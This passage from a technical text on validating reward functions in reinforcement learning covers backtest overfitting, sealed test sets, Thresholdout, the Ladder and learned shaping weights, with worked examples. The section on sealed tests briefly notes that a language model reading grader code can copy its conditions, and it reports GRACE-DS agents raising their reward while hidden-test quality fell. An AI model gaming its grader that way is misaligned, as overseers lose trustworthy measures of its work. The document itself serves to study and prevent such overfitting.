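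The validation window covers the first six months after training ends, and the test window covers months seven to twelve. If policies get worse as their training data age, test scores will be lower than validation scores even without selection bias.

### A strategy selected on a random walk

Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, show that a search on a single history can mislead badly. They simulated 800 days of a price that changes each day by a random amount with an average of zero, so no strategy can have a positive expected profit. Their strategy trades once a month and has four settings: the day it enters the market, how long it stays, the loss at which it exits, and whether it bets on a rise or a fall.

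Sun and Lyuu tried every combination on the first 400 days. The best one had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.62 on those days and −1.02 on the last 400. It had fitted noise. For instance, if the price happens to rise between the 12th and 17th of most months, the search will find a strategy that buys on the 12th and holds for five days.

The selected strategy's Sharpe ratio averaged close to zero on 2,000 new random walks. The fall from 1.62 to about zero was therefore due to selection bias, and the further fall to −1.02 was due to bad luck. With different luck, a worthless strategy could have looked good over the last 400 days, so a single held-out window is also weak evidence.

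Luck matters more in a shorter window. Sun and Lyuu cite a rule from Bailey and colleagues for estimating the best Sharpe ratio among N worthless, independent strategies. The rule divides the expected maximum of N standard normal draws by the square root of the number of years. For 60 such strategies, the expected best ratio is about 3.3 over six months but only 0.7 over 11 years. For three, it is about 1.2 over six months, nearly as high as AlphaZeroBeta's result.

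Different settings of one shaping weight usually produce similar policies, so the real effect is smaller. Even so, a six-month validation window is short for choosing λ₁. Combining the scores from several markets would help, but markets often fall together.

Sun and Lyuu also suggest looking at the settings next to the best one. They tested a strategy that compares two moving averages of the price, first on a random walk and then on a price series where some settings really are profitable. On the random walk, good and bad settings were scattered next to each other, and the best one had made only four trades. On the other series, performance changed smoothly between neighboring settings, and the best setting was surrounded by other good ones. Each result comes from one simulated history, but the check takes little effort. If λ₁ = 0.5 does well while 0.4 and 0.6 do badly, the designer should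 suspect that the good result is due to luck.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

A backtest is a simulated run of a trading strategy on past data. Bailey and colleagues proposed measuring the probability of backtest overfitting, which is how often the strategy with the best backtest in one part of the data falls below the median in the rest. To calculate it, they divide the history into an even number of equal blocks, pick the best strategy using half of the blocks, check its rank in the other half, and repeat this for every possible choice of halves.

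Suppose a designer has trained agents with three different weights on a trading penalty. The table shows their profits in thousands of dollars over four periods that they did not train on.

| Weight | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four. The profits below are for weights 0, 0.5 and 1, in that order.

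| Blocks used to choose | Profits | Winning weight | Profits in the other blocks | Winner's place there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 13, 11, 5 | 0 | 5, 10, 8 | Last |
| 1 and 3 | 15, 10, 7 | 0 | 3, 11, 6 | Last |
| 1 and 4 | 14, 12, 5 | 0 | 4, 9, 8 | Last |
| 2 and 3 | 4, 9, 8 | 0.5 | 14, 12, 5 | Middle |
| 2 and 4 | 3, 11, 6 | 0.5 | 15, 10, 7 | Middle |
| 3 and 4 | 5, 10, 8 | 0.5 | 13, 11, 5 | Middle |

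The winner falls below the median in three of the six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 50%. If past profits did not predict future ones, the winner would fall below the median about a third of the time. The rate is higher here because a weight of 0 had one exceptional period and did poorly in the others.

The 50% probability describes how reliable it is to choose a weight by its profit in half of the data, not the chance that the designer's final choice is bad. Over all four blocks, the designer would choose 0.5, which earned the most in total and didn't come last in any split.

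For a larger number of settings, H, the method gives the worst a rank of 1 and the best a rank of H, and computes

ω = rank of the winner in the other half / (H + 1)

λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)).

This λ, which is unrelated to the reward weights λ₁ and λ₂, is negative when the winner falls below the median. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits where that happens. In the example, last place gives ω = 1/4 and λ ≈ −1.1, and middle place gives ω = 1/2 and λ = 0.

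### Using the probability to reject trading agents

An early application to reinforcement learning was *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, by Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022). They tuned hyperparameters, but the calculation would be the same for reward weights. Their agents traded ten cryptocurrencies at five-minute intervals. The training data ran from February to April 2022 and the test data from 1 May to 27 June, a period with two crashes.

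Gort and colleagues used combinatorial cross-validation. They cut the training period into five equal groups and used all ten ways of choosing three for training and two for validation. For each learning algorithm, they tried 50 hyperparameter settings on all ten splits and kept the one with the best average. They also tuned PPO in two conventional ways, walk-forward with a single validation period and ordinary cross-validation, which holds out one group at a time. To estimate the probability of overfitting, they divided the validation returns into 14 blocks, which gives 3,432 splits, and rejected any agent with a probability of 10% or more.

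| Agent | Probability of overfitting | Decision | Return in the test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary cross-validation | 7.9% | Keep | −55.5% |
| PPO, combinatorial cross-validation | 8.0% | Keep | −35.0% |
| TD3, combinatorial cross-validation | 9.6% | Keep | −59.1% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | Reject | −49.4% |
| SAC, combinatorial cross-validation | 21.3% | Reject | −59.5% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earn higher returns, but the table supports this only weakly. The agent with the lowest probability of overfitting lost more than one of the rejected agents did, and TD3 did almost as badly as SAC. The rank correlation between a low probability and a small loss is 0.4, and with five agents, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in four. All the agents were also tested on the same 58 days.

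The probabilities of overfitting may not be comparable. In the combinatorial method, Gort and colleagues averaged each setting's returns over the ten validation sets before dividing the averages into blocks. One date can then contribute to blocks on both sides of a split, which would make the winning setting's performance look more stable than it was. The walk-forward agent had only one validation set, so this averaging could not lower its probability.

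Gort and colleagues also used the test period to set a trading rule. Their agents sold everything when an index of market volatility passed a threshold. The threshold was the index's average level during the two crashes in the test period, and a trader in April 2022 could not have known that average. This casts doubt on the comparison with a portfolio of equal amounts of all ten currencies, which lost 47.8%.

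### How a test window becomes validation data

Researchers often report how several rewards performed in the test period. The comparison is useful, but if they then choose the best reward, its score is a validation score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, for example, Liu and Yang (2025) trained an agent to set the weights of the 200 largest US companies in a portfolio, using a small number of factors that summarise the companies' returns. Each year, they retrained it on the previous ten years and tested it on the next year. They chose hyperparameters using the years before 2000 and tested on 2000 to 2020.

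They then compared three rewards and two algorithms over those test years. One reward was the logarithm of the portfolio's return. The other two rewarded improvements, one in the Sharpe ratio and one in a similar ratio that counts only losses as risk.

| Reward | PPO, return | PPO, Sharpe ratio | DDPG, return | DDPG, Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log return | 24.6% | 0.94 | 6.3% | 0.42 |
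| Sharpe ratio | 6.3% | 0.41 | −0.9% | 0.03 |
| Downside risk | 22.6% | 0.85 | 8.2% | 0.62 |

The headline result, a return of 24.6% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.94, is the best of the six. It is a fair test result if Liu and Yang chose PPO and log return in advance. They do say they expected log return to work best, because their factors are closely related to returns. If they chose the combination after seeing the table, its score is biased upward. The choice matters a lot because the six returns average about 11%.

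With PPO, log return produces the best agent whichever metric Liu and Yang use. They state this as a general result, but with DDPG the downside-risk reward does better on both metrics in their table. In their gridworld, Booth and colleagues also found that the best reward depended on the algorithm.

Some of the study's conclusions don't depend on this choice. A version of the agent that used five standard factors from the finance literature returned 2.9%, and five of the six combinations beat it.

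A designer who wants to revise the reward after seeing such a table needs new test data. One solution is to choose the reward again each year using only earlier results. The test years from 2000 to 2009 would then be validation data for the 2010 choice, and the reported return for 2010 would come from a reward chosen without looking at that year. The designer would still have to fix the list of rewards and the rule for choosing between them beforehand. If they add a fourth reward because the first three did badly in 2008, then 2008 can't be a fair test of it, however the years are later rearranged.

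### When outcomes arrive late

Insurance claims can take years to settle, which makes it harder to separate past data from future data. Avanzi and colleagues trained an agent to estimate how much an insurer will still have to pay on each open claim. The agent revises its estimate at regular intervals. When the claim settles, the agent receives a reward based on the accuracy of all its estimates. Until then, smaller shaping terms discourage large revisions in periods without payments.

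One of these shaping terms is potential-based except that it switches off when a payment arrives, so it is no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The weight of the accuracy term relative to the shaping terms can therefore affect which policy is best. This weight is one of the settings that Avanzi and colleagues tune.

Splitting by the date of the accident would not work, because a claim from an early accident may settle after the training window ends. Training only on settled claims would avoid this leak, but it would favour claims that settle quickly. Avanzi and colleagues instead use a scheme they call rolling settlement validation. With three equal intervals, it works as follows:

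1. Train on everything that happened in the first interval, including the early history of claims that are still open.
2. Score the agent on claims that people reported in the first interval and that settled in the second.
3. Train again on the first two intervals and score the agent on claims that settled in the third.
4. Average the scores and choose the settings with the best average.
5. Fix those settings, train once more on the whole period, and stop all further learning before the test.

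Suppose each interval lasts four years, and a claim arrives in year 3 and settles in year 7. In the first round, the agent trains on the claim's history in years 3 and 4 without seeing its final cost. The final cost then helps to score the agent, and it becomes part of the training data only in the second round.

Unlike in AlphaZeroBeta, the final agent also trains on the validation data, so it has learned from the most recent data before the test. However, the designer did not score this final policy during tuning, so the settings have to work equally well on a longer training period.

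The scheme only partly removes the preference for quick claims. A claim that takes two intervals to settle can't count towards the score in the first round. The chosen reward weights may therefore suit quick claims better than slow ones, which are often more expensive and make up much of an insurer's future costs.

On five simulated datasets, the agent's estimates averaged 92% of the true total, compared with 123% for a neural network trained on settled claims and 151% for a traditional actuarial method. The neural network's errors on individual claims were slightly smaller than the agent's. This comparison tests the agent as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the rolling scheme contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to tune the same agent with different ways of splitting the data.

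### Whether old windows still represent the future

Careful validation on past data may not help if conditions have since changed. A trading penalty that worked in 2014 may be wrong after a change in fees or interest rates, and an average over 22 windows could favour a reward that did well only in the early ones. Avanzi and colleagues advise using fewer intervals, or discarding the earliest data, when conditions may have changed.

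Their most complex simulated data, for example, cover 40 quarters before the test and include a sudden change at quarter 20. With three equal intervals, the first ends around quarter 13, so the first round trains the agent entirely on the old conditions. The score from that round is some evidence of how well the settings cope with a change, but weaker evidence of which settings are best afterwards.

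However, discarding old windows makes the scores noisier. Sun and Lyuu cite a rule that the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is about one divided by the square root of the number of years. For one market, it would be about 0.3 over AlphaZeroBeta's 11 test years and 0.7 over the last two. AlphaZeroBeta's Sharpe ratios with and without its correlation penalty differed by 0.39, and two years of data from one market might not be enough to detect that difference.

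Keeping the old windows and looking at their scores separately is usually better than dropping them. A reward that did well from 2014 to 2018 and badly since then can have the same average as one that did moderately well throughout, but separate scores show the difference. The designer can also give recent windows more weight, as long as they choose the weights before seeing the scores so that they don't overfit the weights too.

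Sun and Lyuu propose training a neural network to generate price series that resemble the real one, then judging each strategy on many generated series. They tested this on simulated prices, where they could also generate series from the true process. Both kinds of series led to the same verdict in 73 to 100 of the 100 settings they checked in each case. Using many series reduces the risk of fitting the noise in one history, but a generator trained only on calm years has no crash data to learn from.

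## Sealed tests and limits on what they reveal

Held-out data, such as simulator maps or years of prices, gives a fair final score only if nobody has used the results to change the reward function, shaping weights, checkpoint or training length, or to choose which results to report. A sealed test is a set of environments, periods or tasks that meets this condition.

### What a seal has to cover

Hiding the average score is not enough. A designer, or a program that searches for rewards, can also fit a reward to the test by using:

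- **Environment settings.** If the designer knows that the test maps all have narrow corridors, they can tune the reward for corridors without ever seeing a score.
- **Seeds.** Anyone who has the simulator and the seeds can regenerate the test environments and try candidates on them.
- **Grader code.** A language model that can read the scoring program can write a reward that copies its conditions, including its mistakes.
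- **Individual scores.** A list of the maps on which a policy failed gives the designer far more to work with than one average.

If the grader is a trained model, its training data can leak too. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes two precautions for its reward model for agents that operate computers. The model's training set shares no task goal with the benchmarks, and the developers tuned its prompts on separate sets of examples, never on the benchmark answers.

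When researchers let a sealed test influence their choices, they are usually not cheating. They may stop training when the test curve levels off, as happened with a baseline for GERS. They may also save several checkpoints and report the one with the best test score, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that this introduces bias. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2.4 points, the best score will overstate performance by nearly 4 points on average.

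A split can also leave the two sides too similar. *Physical AI* notes that a random split of robot episodes may put the same objects, scenes and instructions on both sides, whereas the CALVIN benchmark holds out a whole environment. In Atari research, tuning should ideally use one set of games and evaluation another, but *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that this has become less common and that many papers now use the same set for both.

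### Opening the test once

A sealed test works best as the last part of a fixed sequence:

1. **Fix the choice rule.** Write down the candidates, the validation score that will decide between them, the number of training runs, the rule for picking a checkpoint, and the size of improvement that will count as a success.
2. **Freeze the reward and the policies.** Apply the rule, then save the reward code, the weights, the trained policies and the analysis. If the claim is about the reward and not one policy, train new policies on new seeds before this point.
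3. **Open the test once.** Score every frozen policy and every baseline together.
4. **Report every run.** Include the seeds that failed. In their checklist for tuning studies, Eimer and colleagues ask researchers to list the tuning seeds and test seeds separately and to state the tuning budget.
5. **Retire or replace the test.** The designer now knows the result, and it will influence whatever they try next. The old test can serve as validation data, but the next final score needs new environments.

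Videos and examples also need a selection rule, because researchers may be inclined to show the best run. *WATERFALL* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to assess rewards, gives the model videos from the training run whose average return is closest to the median.

Software can enforce much of this. In *EvoPolicyGym*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that repeatedly rewrite a program for controlling a robot or playing a game. Each agent has 128 training episodes and can see detailed feedback from them. A server hides 16 validation cases and 32 test cases until the agent has finished, then picks the checkpoint with the best validation score and reports its test score. The agent never sees a validation score, so it can't fit its program to the validation cases either. The test is well sealed but small. With 32 cases scored as success or failure, a 60% success rate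 would have a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

### GRACE-DS: reward weights fixed before the comparison

Fixing a choice in advance is also useful for the weights inside a reward. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, tested language-model agents that build predictive models from tables of data. The agents follow prompts and do not learn by reinforcement, but the benchmark scores their work with a weighted reward:

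reward = 0.55 × performance + 0.15 × planning + 0.30 × code quality,

less any penalties. A serious error, such as training on the hidden answers, sets the reward for that step to zero. Tsymbalov and colleagues compared several ways of organising an agent's work, so they could have picked weights that favoured the one they proposed. They say they fixed the weights before the comparison and never used the final scores or rankings to choose them.

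They then tested 15 sets of weights, running 120 episodes with each. Final quality was measured on a scale where 0 is a trivial model and 1 is a strong reference model. It averaged 0.521 with the original weights and between 0.496 and 0.550 with the others. Every confidence interval for a difference from the original weights included zero. Swapping the weights on performance and code quality changed the average by 0.005, with a confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.049.

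The results are reassuring but imprecise, since they do not rule out differences of 4 or 5 points. Tsymbalov and colleagues also argue that the original weights were not the best of the 15, which would be surprising if they had chosen those weights to maximise the score. Selection bias makes this weaker evidence than it seems, because weights that won an earlier noisy comparison would often fail to win a new one. The written commitment to fix the weights in advance is better protection.

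GRACE-DS also keeps its final test separate from the reward that measures how well the agent worked. Agents can request a validation score, but the evaluator rebuilds the final model in a clean environment and scores it once on hidden test data. This separation revealed a drop in quality when Tsymbalov and colleagues told agents to maximise the reward. In two versions of this experiment, the reward rose by 0.003 and 0.014, while quality on the hidden test fell by 0.050 and 0.039.

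If a company uses the benchmark to choose between eight language models, the hidden test becomes validation data for that choice, even though no agent ever saw the test.

### The XLand-MiniGrid audit

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, followed most of the sealed procedure and recorded the departures from it. The task comes from XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. An agent has 32 steps to pick up a red ball but sees only the area in front of it. An agent with a memory network succeeded on 84% of test maps, compared with 59% for a smaller agent without memory. The first agent may have done better because it remembered what it had seen, which is the obvious explanation, or only because it could count steps, since the reward for success falls with each one.

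Reveron-Fonseca used 64 maps for training, 32 for validation and 64 for testing, then added a sealed set of 64 new maps for the follow-up experiment. The main comparison was between the memory agent and a memoryless agent of the same size that received the current time step as an input. Before any of these runs, Reveron-Fonseca decided that only a lead of at least 15 points would support the memory explanation. The software recorded a hash of the analysis file, a short code that changes if the file does, and would not reopen the sealed maps with a different analysis.

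Knowing the time accounted for most of the original gap between the agents. On the sealed maps, the memory agent scored 95.0% and the memoryless agent 91.7%. This 3.3-point lead was statistically significant, so without the 15-point threshold it could easily have been reported as a success for memory.

After seeing this result, Reveron-Fonseca tested two more agents on the same maps. No policy had trained on those maps, but they were no longer a sealed test for the new agents because the earlier result had prompted these comparisons. The study correctly labels these results exploratory.

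The audit also measured how much scores change when the same policy replays the same maps with different random numbers. This evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between training runs in the memory agent's success rate. It accounted for 76% of the variance in a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had "acquired" the task, which required two consecutive validation scores of at least 75%. Replaying the same saved policies changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. Detecting a 10-point difference between two agents would take 11 training seeds using success rates and 93 using verdicts. Selecting by the number of runs that "solved" the task therefore wastes much of the data.

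### How many episodes a final test needs

If a policy succeeds with probability p in each of n independent episodes, the standard error of its measured success rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 400 episodes and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/400) = 0.0245, or about 2.4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 65%. *WATERFALL* uses 1,000 episodes per policy where the simulator is fast enough, which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Comparing two policies takes more episodes. If their success rates are near 60%, a designer needs about 1,500 independent episodes for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference.

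Episodes on the same map are not independent, because a policy that fails once on a difficult map will probably fail there again. The audit makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. For the agent without memory, whose success rate was about 59%, the variance between maps for a given policy was 0.110 and the variance between attempts on the same map was 0.131. With e maps and m episodes on each, the standard error is

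√(0.110/e + 0.131/(e × m)).

The table applies this to different ways of running 400 episodes.

| Maps | Episodes on each map | Standard error, percentage points | Equivalent number of independent episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 | 400 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.8 | 169 |
| 40 | 10 | 5.5 | 79 |
| 10 | 40 | 10.6 | 21 |

If a simulator can easily generate new maps, it is usually best to run one episode on each. When two policies play the same maps, the estimated difference in their performance is more precise than the table shows, because the difficulty of the shared maps cancels out.

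These errors apply to one policy. In the audit, the true success rates of policies trained with different seeds had a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The standard error for the training method would be about 6.2 points with one training run tested on 400 maps, and about 3.1 points with five runs tested on the same maps. *SEAL* (2026), which trains language-model agents and their learning environments together, chose checkpoints on one set of examples and used a separate set of 400 only for the final evaluation. But it trained once under each condition, so the test can't show how much the results would change with another run.

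### The reusable holdout

A designer may have only a few hundred real road junctions or patient records to test on, and may need to check progress against them several times during development. Statisticians have developed methods for answering repeated questions about such a test set while revealing little about the individual cases.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed one called Thresholdout. The designer can see one set of data freely, which in reward tuning would be the validation environments. A program controls access to a second set, the holdout. The designer chooses a threshold T and a budget B, and the program handles each candidate as follows:

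1. Calculate the candidate's average score on the validation data and on the holdout.
2. Add random noise to T.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than the noisy threshold, return the validation average.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout average with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose T is 0.04 and the budget is 2. The designer sees the validation scores and the answers but not the holdout scores.

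| Candidate reward | Validation score | Holdout score | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.62 | 2 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.037 | 0.60 | 1 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.042 | 0.66 | 1 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.039 | 0.63 | 0 |

D has the highest validation score, but the program's answers show that B and D were overfit, so the designer chooses C. The answer for C is 0.03 too high, because the program doesn't correct differences smaller than the threshold. Because of the noise, changing any one holdout case would hardly affect the answers, so the designer can't use them to fit particular cases.

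Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with random labels, where no classifier can be more than 50% accurate. From 10,000 meaningless variables, an analyst kept those that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both the training data and an ordinary holdout of 10,000 cases. A classifier built from 500 of these appeared to be 63% accurate on the holdout. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. In a second experiment, where 20 variables did predict the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier.

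These experiments used less noise than the mathematical guarantee requires. A later paper, *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), gives an error bound for any choice of threshold and noise. But with T = 0.04 and 95% confidence, that bound is at least 0.04/√0.05 ≈ 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It publishes a new score only if the entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin:

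1. Score the new entry on the test.
2. If the score exceeds the best published score by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publish it.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

The table shows five candidate rewards tested with a margin of 0.02.

| Candidate reward | Test score | Score needed | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.613 | Any | 0.62 |
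| 2 | 0.624 | Above 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.637 | Above 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.655 | Above 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.671 | Above 0.68 | 0.66 |

The designer never learns that the second candidate did slightly better than the first, so they can't build on a difference that may be noise. With a margin of 0.02, the published score can improve only about 50 times, however many candidates the designer submits, which limits how much anyone can learn about the test. With k submissions and n test cases, the worst error grows roughly as (log k/n)^(1/3). If the leaderboard publishes every score, the worst error can grow as √(k/n), the same rate as in the earlier example of combining 60 useless shaping terms.

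Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the margin from the data, as the standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best on the same cases. If two policies have different outcomes on 60 of 400 cases, the margin is about √0.15/√400 = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

To test this version, Blum and Hardt submitted sets of random guesses for 4,000 yes-or-no labels and combined the highest-scoring sets by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard scored the combined guess much better than chance, while the Ladder's score stayed close to the true value. They also rescored 1,785 entries from a real competition with the Ladder, and the rankings hardly changed. The original leaderboard had shown little overfitting, so this result is evidence only that the Ladder does little harm.

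The limit applies to each participant separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. If five colleagues each had their own Ladder on the same test and shared their results, they would need about five times as many cases.

### Why these guarantees fit reinforcement learning poorly

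Both methods were designed for cases where queries take little effort and test cases are scarce. In reinforcement learning, each query usually requires a training run, so a designer may make only 60, but a simulator can often supply as many test cases as needed. The table gives the number of episodes that the worst-case formulas require to keep errors within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

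| How the designer tests | Episodes required |
|---|---|
| One frozen policy, once | 185 |
| 60 policies, all fixed before any test | 390, shared |
| 60 policies, each chosen after earlier scores, with new episodes each time | 23,400 in total |
| The Ladder, 60 policies | About 32,000, shared |
| Thresholdout, 60 policies, budget of 5 | About 6.5 million, shared |

The formulas are conservative, and the experiments show that both methods can work with far less data. But a designer with a simulator can get a stronger guarantee with fewer episodes by generating new environments for each test. Without a simulator, a designer with 400 real cases can still use the Ladder's rule to ignore small differences in score, but the proof doesn't cover a test that small.

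The proofs also assume that test cases are independent draws from one distribution. Repeated episodes on a few maps are not independent, and neither are successive trading days, which need time-ordered splits. Thresholdout requires scores between 0 and 1, so returns outside that range must be rescaled. If returns range from 0 to 5,000, an error of 0.1 on the rescaled score is an error of 500 points in the return.

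Training noise causes a different problem, because both methods evaluate a policy, while the designer wants to choose a reward. If the designer trains ten policies with the same reward and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, as in the audit, the best policy will be about 9 points above the average for that reward. With a 2-point margin, the Ladder may publish several improvements even though the reward never changed, and each score will be roughly correct for its policy. To choose rewards with the Ladder, the designer would have to submit the average of several training runs and set the margin above the standard error of the difference between two such averages. Neither method helps if the metric itself is wrong.

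## Shaping weights that change during training

A fixed shaping weight may suit one stage of training better than another. Early in training, a robot may need a progress bonus to find its dock at all, but once it is skilled it may do better without the bonus. Some designers change the weights while the policy is training. This can replace a long search over fixed weights, but it makes training harder to interpret. It can also give the designer, or a program, many more chances to fit the weights to validation data.

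### Schedules, hand adjustment and learned weights

The simplest option is a schedule that the designer fixes before training. Suppose the wheeled robot's energy weight stays at 0.3 while its progress weight w₁ falls steadily from 0.5 to 0. A direct trip to the dock has a return of 10w₁ − 2, and standing still has a return of 0. Once w₁ drops below 0.2, 60% of the way through training, standing still becomes the best policy, and the rest of the run trains the robot to stay where it is. The designer can avoid this by checking the best policy at several points along the schedule, especially the end.

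A schedule can also change which qualities the reward favours. *StarOR* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn word problems into optimisation programs. For each problem, it searches through possible formulations while training a small temporary add-on to the model. Early in the search, the reward puts more weight on whether a program runs and passes test cases, and later on whether the candidates agree on the answer and the program's structure. The system has no correct answers to check against, so a mistake that most candidates share could still earn a high reward.

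Designers can also watch the training curves and adjust the weights by hand. In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to use tools such as calculators, with a reward that was a weighted sum of three terms. The terms rewarded giving a correct answer, using the same set of tools as a larger "teacher" model, and making only valid tool calls. They changed the weights when one term dominated the others or when training became unstable, and settled on 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. They don't say whether they made these changes within a run or between runs.

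Choi and colleagues then compared these weights with seven alternatives, training one model from scratch with each. The chosen weights came first on all three groups of benchmarks, but beat the next best setting by only 0.22 to 0.44 points. On the mathematics benchmarks, the same weights scored 27.95 in this comparison and 28.63 in the paper's main results, so leads of that size could easily be noise. Removing the valid-call term had a more convincing effect, lowering scores by 2.46 points on questions that require retrieving documents. The comparison used the same benchmarks as the main results, so it isn't an independent test of the weights.

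When the shaping weights are learned, an outer loop scores the policy during training and automatically adjusts the weights in the direction that should raise the score.

Bahrpeyma calls shaping dynamic only if the shaping rule changes after training begins. By this definition, a bonus for completing the next step of a plan is not dynamic, because the rule stays the same even though it rewards different actions as the plan advances.

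### How an outer loop learns a weight

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* how to learn shaping weights by following a gradient, the direction that raises a score fastest. They call this bi-level optimisation, and in the outer loop they score the policy by the original task reward.

The main idea is easiest to see with one weight, w. Let θ be the policy's parameters and α its learning rate. For each action i that the agent tried, let gᵢ be the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Let Rᵢ be the task return that followed the action, and Fᵢ the discounted total of the shaping term before weighting. One policy update is then

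θ′ = θ + α Σ gᵢ(Rᵢ + wFᵢ).

If w had been slightly larger, the new parameters would have differed by

dθ′/dw = α Σ gᵢFᵢ

for each unit of change in w. Let J(θ′) be the expected task return of the updated policy, without any shaping. The chain rule gives

dJ/dw = ∇J(θ′) · α Σ gᵢFᵢ.

The first factor, ∇J(θ′), is the direction in which the policy should change to earn more task reward. The second is the direction in which the shaping term pushes the policy. If the two roughly agree, their product is positive and the outer loop raises the weight; if they conflict, it lowers the weight.

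Suppose a robot chooses between docking, which has a task reward of 1, and circling, which has a task reward of 0. A badly designed shaping term adds a reward of 1 for circling, multiplied by a weight w = 0.4. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the robot docks with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 at the starting value θ = 0. With a learning rate of 1, the average policy update raises θ by 0.25 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.15. At the new value, θ′ = 0.15, the probability of docking is 0.537. The derivative of θ′ with respect to w is −0.25, and the derivative of the task return with respect to θ′ is 0.537 × 0.463 = 0.249. The outer gradient, which is the derivative of the task return with respect to w, is therefore −0.25 × 0.249 ≈ −0.062. An outer learning rate of 1 would lower the weight from 0.4 to about 0.34.

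If this continues, the weight will become negative, and the term will penalise circling. Hu and colleagues report that in some of their tests, the method turned harmful shaping rewards into helpful ones. Their version learns a separate weight for each combination of state and action, so it can use a shaping term in some situations and ignore it in others.

The derivation treats θ as a constant, although earlier values of the weights helped to produce it. Hu and colleagues also give a version that tracks those earlier effects, which is more accurate but takes more computation. In a third version, the policy receives the weights as an input, which makes it possible to calculate directly how a change in the weights would change the policy's actions.

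All three versions need task rewards to evaluate the shaping term. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with boxes, food appeared only in the second half of the animal's life. Until then, every policy would get the same task reward, so ∇J would be zero and the outer loop would not learn to reward opening boxes. The problem is less severe in Hu and colleagues' pole-balancing task, where the agent loses a point whenever the pole falls.

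### Looking beyond the next policy update

A gradient based on one policy update can miss the long-term effect of a weight. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, instead ask where the learning algorithm would end up if it ran until its parameters stopped changing. Let U(θ, w) be the average policy update. At the end point θ*, the update is zero, and differentiating that condition gives

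dθ*/dw = −(∂U/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂U/∂w.

For example, if U = w − 2θ, the end point is θ* = w/2, so raising w by 1 eventually raises θ by 0.5. After a single update with a learning rate of 0.1, θ would be only 0.1 higher, a fifth of the eventual effect.

Gupta and colleagues also let the learned reward combine the task reward, the designer's auxiliary reward and a new term, each with a learned weight. If the auxiliary reward is harmful, the outer loop can set its weight to zero. The outer loop also learns the discount factor, with a penalty for high values. The penalty favours rewards that quickly show whether an action was good, because an agent with a low discount factor can't learn much from rewards that arrive late.

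The formula assumes that training reaches a stable end point, but most real runs stop earlier. The method also deliberately fits the reward to the learning algorithm. Gupta and colleagues prove that a suitable learned reward can cancel a known bias in a common type of policy update. This helps if the algorithm stays the same, but the same reward would apply an unnecessary correction to an algorithm without the bias. As with Booth and colleagues' hand-written rewards, a good result with one learner is weak evidence that the reward will work with another.

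### The learner chases a moving target

Many algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the return, and compare each actual return with its prediction. When the shaping weights change, the predictions become outdated. Suppose the robot's critic has learned that a trip to the dock returns 3, which is correct when w₁ is 0.5. The outer loop then lowers w₁ to 0.3, so the same trip returns 1. The trip is still better than not moving, but its return is now 2 lower than the critic predicts. Until the critic learns the new returns, the algorithm may make the robot less likely to go.

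Qian, Weng and Tan (2023), in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, faced a similar problem with an entire reward function that changes. Their program alternates between training a network to predict a task metric from the rewards it assigns and training a policy on those rewards. To prevent sudden jumps in the reward, it keeps an older copy of the reward network, updates that copy at regular intervals, and trains the policy on a weighted sum of the two networks' outputs. If the current network gives a state a reward of 5, the copy gives it 2, and each has a weight of 0.5, the policy receives 3.5. The reward reaches 5 only after the program updates the copy.

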